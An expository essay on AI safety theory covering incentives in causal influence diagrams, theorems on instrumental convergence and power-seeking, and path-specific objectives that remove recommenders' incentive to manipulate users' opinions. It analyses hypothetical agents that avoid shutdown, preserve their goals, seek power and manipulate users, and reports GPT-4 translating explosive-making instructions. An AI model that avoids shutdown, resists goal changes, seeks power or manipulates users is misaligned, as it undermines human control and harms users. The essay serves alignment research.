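Researchers working with these diagrams began with a broader notion, the *intervention incentive*. As *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) defines it, an agent has this incentive on a variable if it could get more utility by setting that variable directly. Decision analysts call the size of the gain the *value of control*. Carey gives the example of a player who earns 1 for correctly guessing how a hidden fair coin has landed and 0 for a wrong guess, and so expects to earn 0.5. A player who could set the coin to heads would always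 earn 1, so the value of controlling the coin is 0.5.

If the recommender in the news app could set opinions directly, it could make every user's opinion extreme and then show article B. Its click rate would rise from 70% to 90%, so control over the current opinion is worth at least 0.2.

But an agent may have no way to use that control. Carey and colleagues point out that a chess program would always gain from its opponent's immediate resignation, even when it can't cause it. They therefore thought that intervention incentives overstate what shapes an agent's behaviour. Everitt, Fox and colleagues make the same point with Mr Jones, who is deciding whether to water his lawn. He would like to control the weather, but his sprinkler doesn't affect it, just as the Weather Watchers care about snow but can't produce any.

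Value of control is still useful for predicting what an agent would do with new powers. The recommender would gain if users arrived with extreme opinions, but it can't yet reach them before they open the app. If the company let it send notifications, the diagram would need a new arrow from the system's decisions to the user's original opinion. The recommender could then have an instrumental control incentive on that opinion too, even though its objective hadn't changed.

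Carey also defines an *impact incentive*, which covers anything an agent influences by behaving optimally, whether the influence helps it or is only a side effect. Suppose article B comes with a video that drains the user's phone battery, and the battery level doesn't affect clicks. Every optimal policy shows B and therefore drains the battery. The recommender has an impact incentive on the battery, although "incentive" is an odd word for a side effect that doesn't help it.

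| | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive | Impact incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's original opinion | Yes | No | No |
| User's current opinion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Phone battery | No | No | Yes |

### Incentive and intention

An instrumental control incentive follows from the objective and the environment, so two optimal agents in the same situation have the same incentives. Intention concerns why a particular agent chose a particular policy. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues turn the test from the office example, whether an agent would be content to switch policy if the effect were guaranteed, into a formal condition:

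$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \leq \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}[U_{Y_{\pi \mid W}}]$$

The agent follows the policy π but could have followed π̂. *Y* is a set of variables, and *W* describes the circumstances in which those variables take the values π would have given them, even though the agent follows π̂. If π̂ does at least as well as π in those circumstances, then the agent preferred π because it would produce those values.

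*Y* can contain several variables because people often act for several reasons. In one of the paper's examples, Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and get a tax deduction. None of these reasons would be enough by itself. Her donation also puts her on the charity's mailing list. The definition requires *Y* to be as small as possible, so it includes her three reasons but not the mailing list.

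The set of circumstances must also be as small as possible. Ward and colleagues imagine a recommender that tries to maximise watch time and whose user sometimes falls asleep with the app running. The recommender intends the user to watch when its choice of programme makes the difference, but not when the user is asleep, because the app would then record the same watch time whatever the recommender chose.

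Their definition also uses a model of the agent's beliefs. In an example they take from the philosophical literature, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis doesn't intend to kill the pedestrian, because he doesn't know who it is. An engineer's diagram of the world can therefore be accurate and still be the wrong one for judging what a system intended.

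To apply this account to the news app, we need to know how often users with extreme opinions click on article A. Suppose they also click on it 90% of the time. If half the users were going to become extreme anyway, A would get clicks 75% of the time, compared with 70% for B. The recommender would then have no reason to show B, so on this account it shows B with the intention of shifting opinions.

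Suppose instead that users click on A 60% of the time whether or not their opinions are extreme. If half of them were going to become extreme anyway, A would still get only 60%, and the recommender would do better to keep showing B, which extreme users like. Shifting opinions is then not a sufficient reason for showing B. But the instrumental control incentive is present in both cases, because it is calculated for showing B and doesn't depend on how often extreme users click on A. The incentive seems the better guide here for an engineer worried about manipulation, because the recommender would still switch to A if headlines stopped changing opinions.

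An agent can also have an instrumental control incentive on a variable without intending to influence it when the effect is bad for the agent. Suppose users who keep their original opinion click on B 90% of the time, and those with an extreme opinion click on it 60% of the time. B now gets 75%, which still beats A's 60%, but it would get 90% if it left opinions alone. The two sides of the formula differ, so the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on opinions even though the shift reduces its clicks. It does not intend the shift, which is an unwelcome side effect of showing a popular article. The formal incentive therefore means that how well the agent does depends on how its decision affects the variable, and the agent may do better if the variable is left alone.

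Despite these differences, Ward and colleagues prove that the same graphical test works for intention. An agent can intend to influence a variable only if a directed path runs from its decision through that variable to its utility. Engineers who remove every such path therefore rule out both the incentive and the intention.

Because a system's beliefs are hard to inspect, Ward and colleagues also propose a behavioural test, in which an experimenter guarantees the outcome and checks whether the system acts differently. They apply the test to earlier experiments on CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the agent still went to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Another agent, trained with coins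 in many places, changed its route.

They also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. They told it to get a user to say "banana" and explained that the user would do so only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 hinted at monkeys until the user mentioned one, then moved on to bananas. This is consistent with GPT-4 intending the user to say "monkey" as a means to its goal.

Another conversation was harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, or that the name made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Either way, the added sentence did more than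 guarantee that the user knew how to make C-4, so the test couldn't isolate the reason for the translation. Ward and colleagues prove that the test matches their formal definition only for a system that responds optimally to every change and never switches policy without a strict gain. They think GPT-4 may roughly meet this standard, but acknowledge it is unclear how far language models do.

### Rewording the outcome

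A pure-outcome objective gives a click the same score whether or not the headline changed the user's opinion first. An engineer who dislikes what the recommender does could score reading time, subscription renewals or reported satisfaction instead, but users' opinions probably affect all of these too. Someone whose views have become extreme may read for longer and be very satisfied with articles that agree with them. The diagram still has a path from the article through the user's opinion to the score, so it still admits an incentive to change that opinion.

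With the new numbers, article A might get the higher score. But a real recommender chooses from thousands of articles, and it needs to find only one that raises the score more by changing opinions than any other article does by other means.

An outcome objective also gives a system no reason to prefer a harmless option over a harmful one that works equally well. In Ward and colleagues' example of the watch-time recommender, each user prefers either comedy or drama, and the recommender has this information. Users will watch whatever they prefer, but they will also watch anything addictive. The recommender therefore gets a perfect score whether it matches each user's taste or shows addictive programmes.

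The engineer could instead make opinions part of the outcome by deducting 0.3 points whenever a user ends up with an extreme one. Article B's expected score then falls to 0.7 − 0.15 = 0.55, and the recommender shows A. But opinions now affect the score directly as well as through clicks, so the recommender may gain by working against a friend who is about to persuade the user of something extreme, much as the heating system gained by locking out a colleague.

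The recommender would have no incentive to influence opinions if its objective scored only an outcome that opinions don't affect, such as how fast the article loads. But loading speed is useless for choosing articles people want to read, and most outcomes a publisher cares about depend partly on what readers think.

An engineer can also remove a path from the diagram without removing the behaviour. Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe *actor-critic* systems, in which one component, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, scores them. The actor's utility is the critic's score, and the critic's utility depends on how well it predicts the real reward. No path in the diagram runs from the actor's action through the state of the world to the actor's utility, so by the test above the actor has no instrumental control incentive on the state. But the critic learns to give high scores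 to actions that lead to high reward, including those that do so by changing the state. The actor then behaves as if it were trying to control the state. The test doesn't cover this case because it assumes a single decision-maker in an environment that doesn't adapt to it, and the critic does adapt.

To keep scoring clicks without creating the incentive, the engineers would have to stop counting the system's effect on clicks through changed opinions, which is the aim of path-specific objectives. They would have to do this separately for each objective and diagram, because the directed-path test applies to one decision problem at a time. For the same reason, the test can't establish that most goals would give an agent reason to seek the same kinds of influence, which requires theorems about whole sets of goals.

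## What the theorems on instrumental convergence show

*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different final goals (goals they value for their own sake) would pursue the same means, such as survival, resources and power. If the claim is true, an engineer who didn't know a capable system's objective could still predict some of what it would try to influence.

The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro made an early version of the claim in 2008. According to *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012), he argued that advanced AI systems will probably have "basic drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The philosopher Bostrom thinks the word "drive" misleadingly suggests an urge. Most people file a tax return, for example, because not filing would get in the way of other things they want, not because they have an urge to file.

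In Bostrom's version of the thesis, achieving certain instrumental goals would raise an agent's chance of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. An agent whose goal extends into the future can usually do more for that goal if it still exists. It also has a reason to prevent changes to that goal, because a later version of itself with a different goal would stop working towards the present one. Bostrom allows exceptions, such as an agent that might change its own goals so that others can trust it to keep a bargain.

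He combines this with the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. We can therefore infer little about a system's final goal from its intelligence, but convergence is supposed to make some of its behaviour predictable.

### Useful, pursued, and pursued to a dangerous degree

Bostrom's statement infers what an agent would do from what would be useful to it. The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates these two claims. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), grants that being a billionaire might help him but says he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it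 would take more than the money.

Even if many agents would pursue power, they might not pursue much of it. Most people want some money and influence, but very few try to rule the world. Warnings that power-seeking AI could end human control of the future depend on a stronger claim, which Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. The claim is that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue certain means so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who are sympathetic to worries about convergence, similarly argue that a state that seeks power won't necessarily obliterate its competitors, since it may care at least modestly about the people who live in them.

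### Counting goals

An early theorem on convergence assumed that an agent's utility depends on "resources". The online post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* objects that this does not explain what resources are or why an AI's goal must depend on them. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) drops the assumption and derives its result from the layout of the environment.

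Turner and colleagues model the environment as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state. That probability depends only on the present state and the action. A *reward function* assigns a number to each state. They hold the environment fixed and ask how the optimal policy changes as the reward function varies.

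They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here *s* is a state, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward loses value with each step of delay. *V*\*<sub>R</sub>(*s*, γ) is the total reward that an optimal agent with reward function *R* would expect from *s* onwards. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent is already in *s* and can't affect that reward. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. 𝔼<sub>R</sub> is the average over reward functions, so a state has high power if an agent starting there would do well on average across the goals it might have.

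Suppose a robot stands between two doors and can't come back through either. Behind the left door is a cupboard where it shuts down for good. Behind the right door is a corridor leading to a library, a kitchen and a workshop. The robot can enter any one of these but must then stay there. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, the cupboard's average reward is 1/2, so its power is 1/2. A robot in the corridor can pick the best of three rooms, and the highest of three such numbers averages 3/4, so the corridor's power is 3/4.

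These figures depend on how likely each reward function is. If the only possible goal were to reach the cupboard, the cupboard would have the most power. To avoid choosing one set of probabilities, Turner and colleagues look at *permutations*, which keep the same rewards but change which states receive them.

Suppose the four end states have rewards of 4, 3, 2 and 1 in some order. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible orders. The robot maximises its average reward over unlimited time, so only its end state matters.

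| Reward in the cupboard | Best reward through the right door | Better door | Permutations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | Left | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | Right | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | Right | 6 |
| 1 | 4 | Right | 6 |

The robot goes left in 6 permutations and right in 18. Other rewards can produce ties. If three of the end states are worth 1 and the other is worth 0, the right door is better when the 0 is in the cupboard, and otherwise the doors are equally good. But no set of rewards makes the left door better in more permutations than the right door.

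The general proof swaps rewards instead of listing the permutations. If a reward function makes the left door better, swapping the cupboard's reward with the library's gives the library the highest reward, which makes the right door better. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so at least as many favour the right door as the left. In this example the share favouring the right door rises to three quarters because the cupboard's reward can also be swapped with the kitchen's or the workshop's.

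Turner and colleagues prove a similar result for any environment in which one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, under some conditions on how the sets overlap. "Contains a copy" means that swapping some states' labels turns the smaller set into part of the larger one. "Most" means that at least half of the permutations that favour one set over the other favour the larger.

Engineers often represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can't leave. If the agent could instead end up in several other states, avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts kill the player. Losing leads to one "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of long-run outcomes available. Staying alive is therefore optimal for most reward functions, even though most of them don't resemble the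 game's usual scoring.

The optimal action isn't always the one that leads to more power. Turner and colleagues give an environment in which one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3. When rewards are random, the action leading to less power is optimal two thirds of the time, because going through the state with more power is usually a detour.

### What "most reward functions" leaves out

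The count weights every permutation of the rewards equally, but engineers choose rewards to get the behavior they want. If every customer wants tools carried, companies will reward the workshop, and all the robots will go right. If every customer wants a robot that puts itself away at night, companies will reward the cupboard, and none of the robots will go right. The share of robots that go right therefore depends on what customers want, and it need not be close to 18 in 24.

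Turner and colleagues recognise this limit. They say that, without other information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to encourage power-seeking under their conditions, but that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that it may still be hard to specify one that does not encourage bad power-seeking.

Their theorems also cover only optimal policies in environments that the agent can fully observe, and trained systems are rarely optimal. Turner and colleagues note that a person could, in a sense, choose the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that this person has the power to win. They therefore suggest a version of their measure that depends on what an agent knows how to do. Under that version, if the robot can open only the kitchen door, the corridor gives it no more power than the cupboard would.

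A follow-up by Turner and Tadepalli (2022), *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replaces optimality with a weaker condition. A way of making decisions is *retargetable* if changing some setting, such as the reward used in training, can redirect it from one outcome to others. If trainers can send the robot to whichever room they reward, most settings will send it through the right door, even if it takes a clumsy route. The result addresses the objection that real systems aren't optimal. But it is still a count of settings, so it doesn't establish which settings trainers will use or what goal a system will learn from them.

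### Random desires and even odds

Gallow asks how much convergence there would be if an AI's desires were random. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires assign a number to every way the world could be, and makes three assumptions about those numbers. Their expected value is the same for every world. Sia is as likely to value a world at a given amount above this average as at the same amount below it. The numbers for different worlds are statistically independent.

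If Sia then has to choose once between two acts, she is equally likely to choose either, whatever they are. If there are more than two, she is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. An act with a certain result has the same value to her as that result, and this value may be very high or very low. The value of an act with many possible results is a weighted average of their values, and averages tend to be closer to the middle. The more predictable act is therefore more likely to be the best available, and also more likely to be the worst. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia chooses among three acts with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%.

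Sia also tends to keep her present desires. Suppose she can either keep them and then choose between prizes *a* and *b*, or adopt new desires that will make her choose *a*. If she keeps them, she can get *a* or *b* with her desires unchanged, whichever she now prefers. Changing them is better only if she now prefers getting *a* with new desires to both of those results. If the values she assigns to the three results come from the same distribution, this happens one time in three.

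*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. It argues that an agent that abandons a goal no longer has that goal, so abandoning it isn't a failure to take the means to a goal the agent has. A defender of Bostrom can reply that Sia chooses whether to change her desires while she still has the old ones, so if she maximises expected utility, she judges the change by those old desires.

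Finally, Sia tends to make choices that leave her more choices later, for the same reason that the robot tends to go right. Under Gallow's assumptions, the robot also goes right three times out of four if the numbers for the four end states come from the same distribution. He therefore agrees with Turner and colleagues about the doors, but he denies that keeping more choices amounts to surviving or acquiring resources.

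Gallow gives an example in which Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Playing leads to more possible later choices, so a Sia who settles on a whole plan at the start is much more likely to play than to take the safe option. Eliminating humanity would not clearly give her more choices either, since other agents tend to force decisions on her. Gallow concludes that, if Sia's desires are random, we should not think it more likely than not that she will promote her own survival, improve her own thinking or acquire resources.

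That conclusion sounds stronger than his results. The robot is as likely to choose one complete plan as another, such as "go left" or "go right and enter the kitchen". But three of its four plans avoid the cupboard, so it avoids shutdown three times in four. The probability that an agent protects itself is the sum of the probabilities of all the plans in which it does so. In his closing summary, Gallow claims more carefully that for most of the means on Bostrom's list, there are some decisions in which Sia is no more likely to pursue them than not. Bostrom claimed only that his means are useful in a wide range of situations, so a few such decisions don't refute him.

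Discussing a draft titled *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow answers a related objection. Plans with many later choices are more numerous, which favours them, but they also tend to be less predictable, which counts against them. He says he has no idea which effect would be stronger in a particular realistic case.

Gallow's assumption that the numbers for different worlds are unrelated is also doubtful, because an agent will probably value similar worlds similarly. If the library, kitchen and workshop were so alike that the robot valued them equally, it would gain nothing from being able to choose among them, and its chance of going right would fall from three quarters to one half. Gallow asks his critics which probabilities they would use instead of his, and defenders of convergence need to answer the same question.

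### Predicting power-seeking without knowing the goal

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) looks for conditions under which power-seeking is predictable even when an agent's goals are unknown. His "random agent" maximises expected utility. He assumes that all ways of swapping utilities between outcomes are equally likely, that no kind of utility function has zero probability in advance, and that the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes. Unlike Gallow, he doesn't assume utilities are independent of each other.

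Tarsney measures power by the range of probability distributions over outcomes that an agent could bring about. For example, someone who can choose between a certain win and a certain loss can also toss a coin to decide, which gives a 50% chance of each. One position gives more power than another if it offers a larger range. He defines "larger" in four ways, and how confidently one can predict the agent's choice depends on which of them applies.

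| How the larger range relates to the smaller one | Which position a random agent chooses |
|---|---|
| Contains all of it and something more | The larger range, with a probability above 50% |
| Contains all of it, with room to spare in every direction | The larger range, almost certainly |
| Contains a copy of it with outcomes relabelled, and something more | The larger range, with a probability of at least 50% |
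| Contains a relabelled copy, with room to spare in every direction | The larger range, with a probability above 50% |

The two doors fit the third row because swapping the labels of the cupboard and the library turns the left door's only outcome into one of the right door's. The row guarantees only 50% because it also covers cases where the extra options are useless.

Tarsney makes a stronger case for survival as an instrumental goal than Gallow does. A surviving agent can choose to do nothing, while a destroyed agent can no longer affect the world. If doing nothing leads to the same outcomes as being destroyed, survival offers every outcome that destruction offers and usually more. Tarsney admits that this is an idealisation. The outcomes are the same only if the agent doesn't care whether it exists. Gallow considers agents that may care about what they do and how a result comes about,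 and such an agent could prefer being destroyed to doing nothing. His doubts about survival therefore apply much less to a pure-outcome objective that ignores the agent's own existence.

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so neither option's range of possibilities contains the other's. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what a random agent will choose. To illustrate his proof with the four end states, suppose the robot can choose either a veto, which rules out one end state and gives each of the others a probability of 1/3, or a boost, which gives one end state a probability of 1/2 and each of the others 1/6.

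An easily pleased robot, which values three end states at 1 and the fourth at 0, prefers the veto, because ruling out the bad end state gives it an expected utility of 1, while the boost gives it 5/6. A hard-to-please robot, which values one end state at 1 and the other three at 0, prefers the boost, which gives it 1/2 instead of 1/3. We therefore need to know whether random agents tend to be easily pleased before we can say which option a random agent would probably choose.

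The prediction is more reliable when an agent could gain almost complete control. An agent that could bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty would do well whatever its goal was. Tarsney therefore expects convergence to be more informative about an AI system with a good chance of such control than about one with many rivals, for which seeking power is risky and uses up resources.

One of Gallow's objections is that power is trivially useful if it just means the ability to achieve one's ends at no cost. Tarsney replies that his results also imply that agents may accept costs or risks to gain power. He adds that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough reason to worry. This is probably the best answer to Gallow's point about even odds. But the 50% figure would apply to a real system only if its goals were chosen more or less at random,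 and Tarsney doesn't argue that they would be.

### From theorems to disempowerment

Thorstad accepts the theorem of Turner and colleagues but argues that it doesn't support Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. The theorem shows that most reward functions favour keeping options open, and an agent that wants to save whales or help people may also do better that way. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal agents would often accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

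Tarsney's discussion of rivalry gives the best support for that conjecture. If friends are so deferential that they will order whatever pizza any one of them suggests, each has complete power over the order without reducing anyone else's. But if agents want different things and won't defer, one can be sure of getting what it wants only if the others can't stop it. An AI system whose goals differ from people's would then have some reason to reduce their power. How far it would go depends on how much it cares about other things, as with Thorstad and the bank.

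Thorstad also doubts that the threat would last, because engineers could change the number of end states. They could replace the cupboard with a large set of connected rooms, which he calls Dreamland. Agents could move freely between the rooms but never leave, and in each room they would do something harmless, such as counting sheep. With ten rooms in Dreamland and three end states behind the right door, the highest reward would be in Dreamland in 10 of every 13 permutations. By the same reasoning as before, most goals would now send the robot to Dreamland instead of through the right door.

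If that is correct, engineers can easily make agents harmless. If it isn't, the likely reason is that a sophisticated agent would see that the rooms are all much the same. But then the number of states behind a door does not reliably predict what an agent will do, which also weakens the original argument about shutdown.

Defenders can answer that people will train AI systems on goals that concern the outside world, because they want the systems to do useful work. An agent with such a goal would have little interest in Dreamland, however many rooms it had. This is a good reason not to rely on Dreamland, but it depends on facts about which goals people train, and the theorem does not include those facts.

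Thorstad's deepest objection is that permutations of an agent's goals don't affect what it does. A robot that values the cupboard most will enter it, even though 18 of the 24 permutations of its rewards would send it elsewhere. The permutations matter only if the robot could easily have ended up with one of them. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and it isn't plausible that he could easily have had those values the other way round. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of permutations that favour crime, but it doesn't make him more likely to commit a crime.

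A defender can reply that some permuted goals are almost as simple as the intended one. Swapping the rewards of two states makes the description only slightly longer, so a training process that favours simple goals wouldn't necessarily exclude the swapped version. Training can separate the two if it includes situations where they lead to different behaviour, but such situations are harder to arrange when they involve real power over people.

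Thorstad is more optimistic because language models learn from a vast range of human writing. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It said it would not infect every living person with tumours to speed up its research. The answer suggests that the model can recognise a disastrous reading of its instructions, but it is weak evidence about what a system with the power to act would do.

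### What this means for designing an objective

The theorems describe what is true across many goals, but a designer needs only one suitable goal. The robot already goes to the cupboard under six of its 24 permutations. Any behaviour is optimal for some preference over histories. Similarly, Gallow proves that any available act is best under some desires, if the agent can care about what it does as well as what results. So an objective can make it optimal to leave people in control, at least in any one decision.

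Tarsney discusses one kind of goal that might do this, an aversion to seeking power that is strong enough to outweigh whatever the agent would gain from the power. He thinks that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, such an aversion is no more likely than an attraction to power, so on average power-seeking might still be more common than its opposite. But that average doesn't apply to an agent whose designer deliberately built in the aversion.

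Suitable objectives exist, but they may still be hard to write or to train into a system. The proportion of permutations that favour shutdown doesn't measure this difficulty, because a goal's rarity doesn't determine how hard it is to describe or instil. The objective also has to make the system useful, which rules out a robot that always goes to the cupboard.

Suppose the robot's owners ask it to fetch tools from the workshop on some days and to enter the cupboard on others. No fixed set of rewards for the four end states makes it do both, because the best door would be the same every day. The owners could make the rewards depend on the request, but if the robot can score more on days when they ask for tools, it has a reason to influence what they ask for.

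## Removing the reward for influence, or penalising the influence itself

The robot's owners could change how they score it so that it has no reason to influence their requests. Each morning they would work out what they would have requested if the robot had not tried to sway them, and score its actions against that request. The robot would then gain nothing by talking them into wanting tools. Farquhar and colleagues call this a *path-specific objective* because it counts only the effects an action has through permitted causal paths.

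The owners could also keep the original score and deduct points whenever the robot influences something. Such penalties can give an agent a motive to control things it would otherwise have left alone, whereas path-specific objectives permit harmful side effects that the agent has no motive to cause.

### Fixing the delicate state

An engineer who wants a path-specific objective starts by naming the delicate state, such as users' opinions. The engineer then chooses a baseline action and computes what the delicate state would have been under it. Every action gets the score it would earn if the delicate state had that value, whatever the action would really do to it:

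$$U_{\mathrm{PS}}(a) = \mathbb{E}\left[U_{a,\,Z_{\bar a}}\right]$$

Here *a* is the action being evaluated, *ā* is the baseline action and *Z* is the delicate state. *Z*<sub>ā</sub> is the value that *Z* would take if the system did *ā*, and the formula gives the expected utility of doing *a* while *Z* keeps that value. Farquhar and colleagues also subtract the baseline action's utility, but this doesn't change which action is best because it is the same number for every action.

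In the news app, the delicate state is the user's current opinion, and the baseline can be article A, which doesn't change opinions. Users who keep their original opinion click on A 60% of the time and on article B 50% of the time. A therefore now scores 0.6 and B scores 0.5, so the recommender shows A. B no longer gets credit for the extra clicks from making users' opinions extreme.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that this works in general. Fixing the delicate state has the same effect on the scores as deleting the arrow from the article to the user's current opinion. No chain of arrows then leads from the decision through the opinion to the click, so Carey and colleagues' directed-path test shows that the system has no instrumental control incentive over the opinion. If the system acts repeatedly, the engineer must also delete the arrows from the rest of the world into the delicate state.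 Otherwise today's article could change the user's reading history, which could then change tomorrow's opinion.

The ice-cream agent shows how such a system behaves when the delicate state changes for some other reason. Suppose its designers treat the position of the person on the short path as delicate and fix it at its present value. While the person is there, the short route scores 0 even after a push, because the score assumes that the person is still in the way. The long route scores 1, so the agent takes it even without a penalty for barging. But if the person falls into the river by accident, the agent takes the short route.

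Farquhar and colleagues tested this with an agent that chose at random on 10% of its steps, and so sometimes knocked the person in without any motive to. It averaged 1.43 points of ice cream, compared with 1 when it took no random steps. When the score also deducted 11 points for barging, a penalty the agent never saw in training, it averaged 0.9, while an ordinary agent got −1. They think designers will often want this flexibility. A drawback is that an agent with no reason to put the person in the river also has no reason to pull them out.

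### Influence without a motive

Suppose the publisher adds article C. Users with their original opinion click on it 65% of the time, and its headline gives half of all users extreme opinions, as B's does. With opinions fixed at their baseline value, C scores 0.65 and beats A's 0.6. The recommender would choose C even if headlines had no effect on opinions, so it isn't showing C in order to change anyone's mind. But half the users still end up with extreme opinions.

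Cases like Article C may have a systematic cause rather than being bad luck. Farquhar and colleagues consider a user for whom the most interesting content, given their present views, is also the content most likely to radicalise them. A recommender that looks only for interesting content would radicalise this user without having any incentive to do so.

Farquhar and colleagues compare the property they need, stability, to a puzzle box that opens easily when pressed in the right places but survives any amount of random fumbling. They also borrow computing's distinction between protection against accidents and protection against deliberate attack. A website that makes users type a project's name before deleting it prevents most accidental deletions, but doesn't stop anyone who wants to do damage. Path-specific objectives suit parts of the world that are protected against accidents but not against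 attack. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, since most people think critically and hear arguments from many directions. That is less convincing for people who get most of their news from a single recommender.

Farquhar and colleagues simulated content recommendation with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who clicked also became more loyal, so the system served them more often. The path-specific objective held users' preferences fixed in the scoring, but not their loyalty, assuming that it is wrong to influence people's tastes but fine to win return visits with good service. It reduced the drift in preferences without eliminating it, while loyalty changed about as much as before. Accuracy barely fell, and training took less than 15% longer.

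Some drift remained because accurate recommenders show people the same topics repeatedly, and the simulated users grew fonder of whatever they saw. The simulation also included an earlier method, which moves recommenders between groups of users so that they rarely benefit from their own past influence. This slowed learning and at first seemed to reduce the drift. But the recommenders eventually became more accurate, which made their users' preferences drift further.

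### What the engineer has to get right

The scores depend on how many users would click on B if their opinions developed as they would under A, which never actually happens. Experiments can supply the answer for a single decision but, as Farquhar and colleagues explain, not over several steps. Suppose article B enters a user's reading history. The history then affects tomorrow's opinion and, separately, tomorrow's clicks, because people rarely read the same thing twice. The objective blocks the effect on opinion but counts the separate effect on clicks. The history would therefore have to contain A when determining the user's opinion and B when determining that separate effect, and no real user has such a history.

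In a simulation, the engineer can calculate the answer anyway because they wrote the rules, but elsewhere they need extra assumptions or an approximation. A poor approximation may lead the system to choose worse articles, but it still removes the incentive as long as the value it gives for the delicate state doesn't depend on what the system does.

The engineer also needs a complete list of delicate variables. Suppose article B makes some users anxious, anxious users click more, and this raises B's click rate among users with their original opinion from 50% to 65%. Holding opinions fixed doesn't exclude these extra clicks, so B now beats A and the recommender is rewarded for making people anxious. To remove this incentive, the engineer would have to think of anxiety, add it to the diagram and find a way to estimate it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that psychological states are hard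 to observe.

They give five reasons for putting something on the list:

- There may be no defensible ranking of its values, as with political views.
- Designers may be unable to describe the ranking they have in mind.
- They may be unable to enforce it, for instance when the delicate state is the mechanism that calculates the reward.
- Rewarding it may be illegal, as it could be for a system that trades an asset and can move the asset's price.
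- Designers may want to keep roles separate, as when a judge applies the law without regard to the political consequences.

These reasons help, but they don't settle every case. A designer who worried about compulsive use of the app would have put loyalty on the list too.

A badly chosen baseline can bring back the behaviour the method was meant to prevent. Suppose the app has been showing B to everyone for a year, so an engineer uses that as the baseline. The scores are then calculated as if half of all users were extreme, whichever article the recommender picks. If users click on A 60% of the time whatever their opinions, A scores 0.6 and B scores 0.7, so the recommender goes back to showing B. It still has no instrumental control incentive over opinions, because its choices can't change the opinions used to calculate the scores, but it gets credit for clicks from users whom B made extreme.

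Farquhar and colleagues recommend using a trustworthy policy as the baseline and simulating how the delicate state would develop under it. If engineers can't do that, they can use a rule for how the delicate state usually develops, or freeze it at a recorded value. Everitt and colleagues, for example, proposed a frozen model of a user's preferences. Freezing suits short periods, but after ten years it would leave the recommender serving tastes the user had outgrown. In the simulation, all three baselines reduced drift by similar amounts, though the policy baseline, which picked topics at random, did slightly better.

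Several earlier proposals are path-specific objectives with different delicate variables and baselines. For example, if the delicate variable is whether anyone orders a shutdown, fixing it gives *causal indifference*, in which an agent plans for both possibilities but ignores its influence on which one occurs.

### Welcome influence

People sometimes want a system to change their preferences. Someone who wants to learn to enjoy opera would welcome a recommender that gradually led them there. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues that causal analysis alone can't distinguish this from manipulation, because the difference lies in the user's *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about what preferences to have. The paper raises the same objection to penalising "unnatural" changes in preferences, where a natural change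 is whatever would happen if the user saw random recommendations. Random recommendations would probably not teach anyone to enjoy opera, so the penalty would discourage a change that this user wants.

A path-specific objective stops the system from aiming at the change that the opera learner wants, though it doesn't rule the change out. That may be an acceptable loss for a news app but is much harder to accept for a tutoring system, whose purpose is to change what people know.

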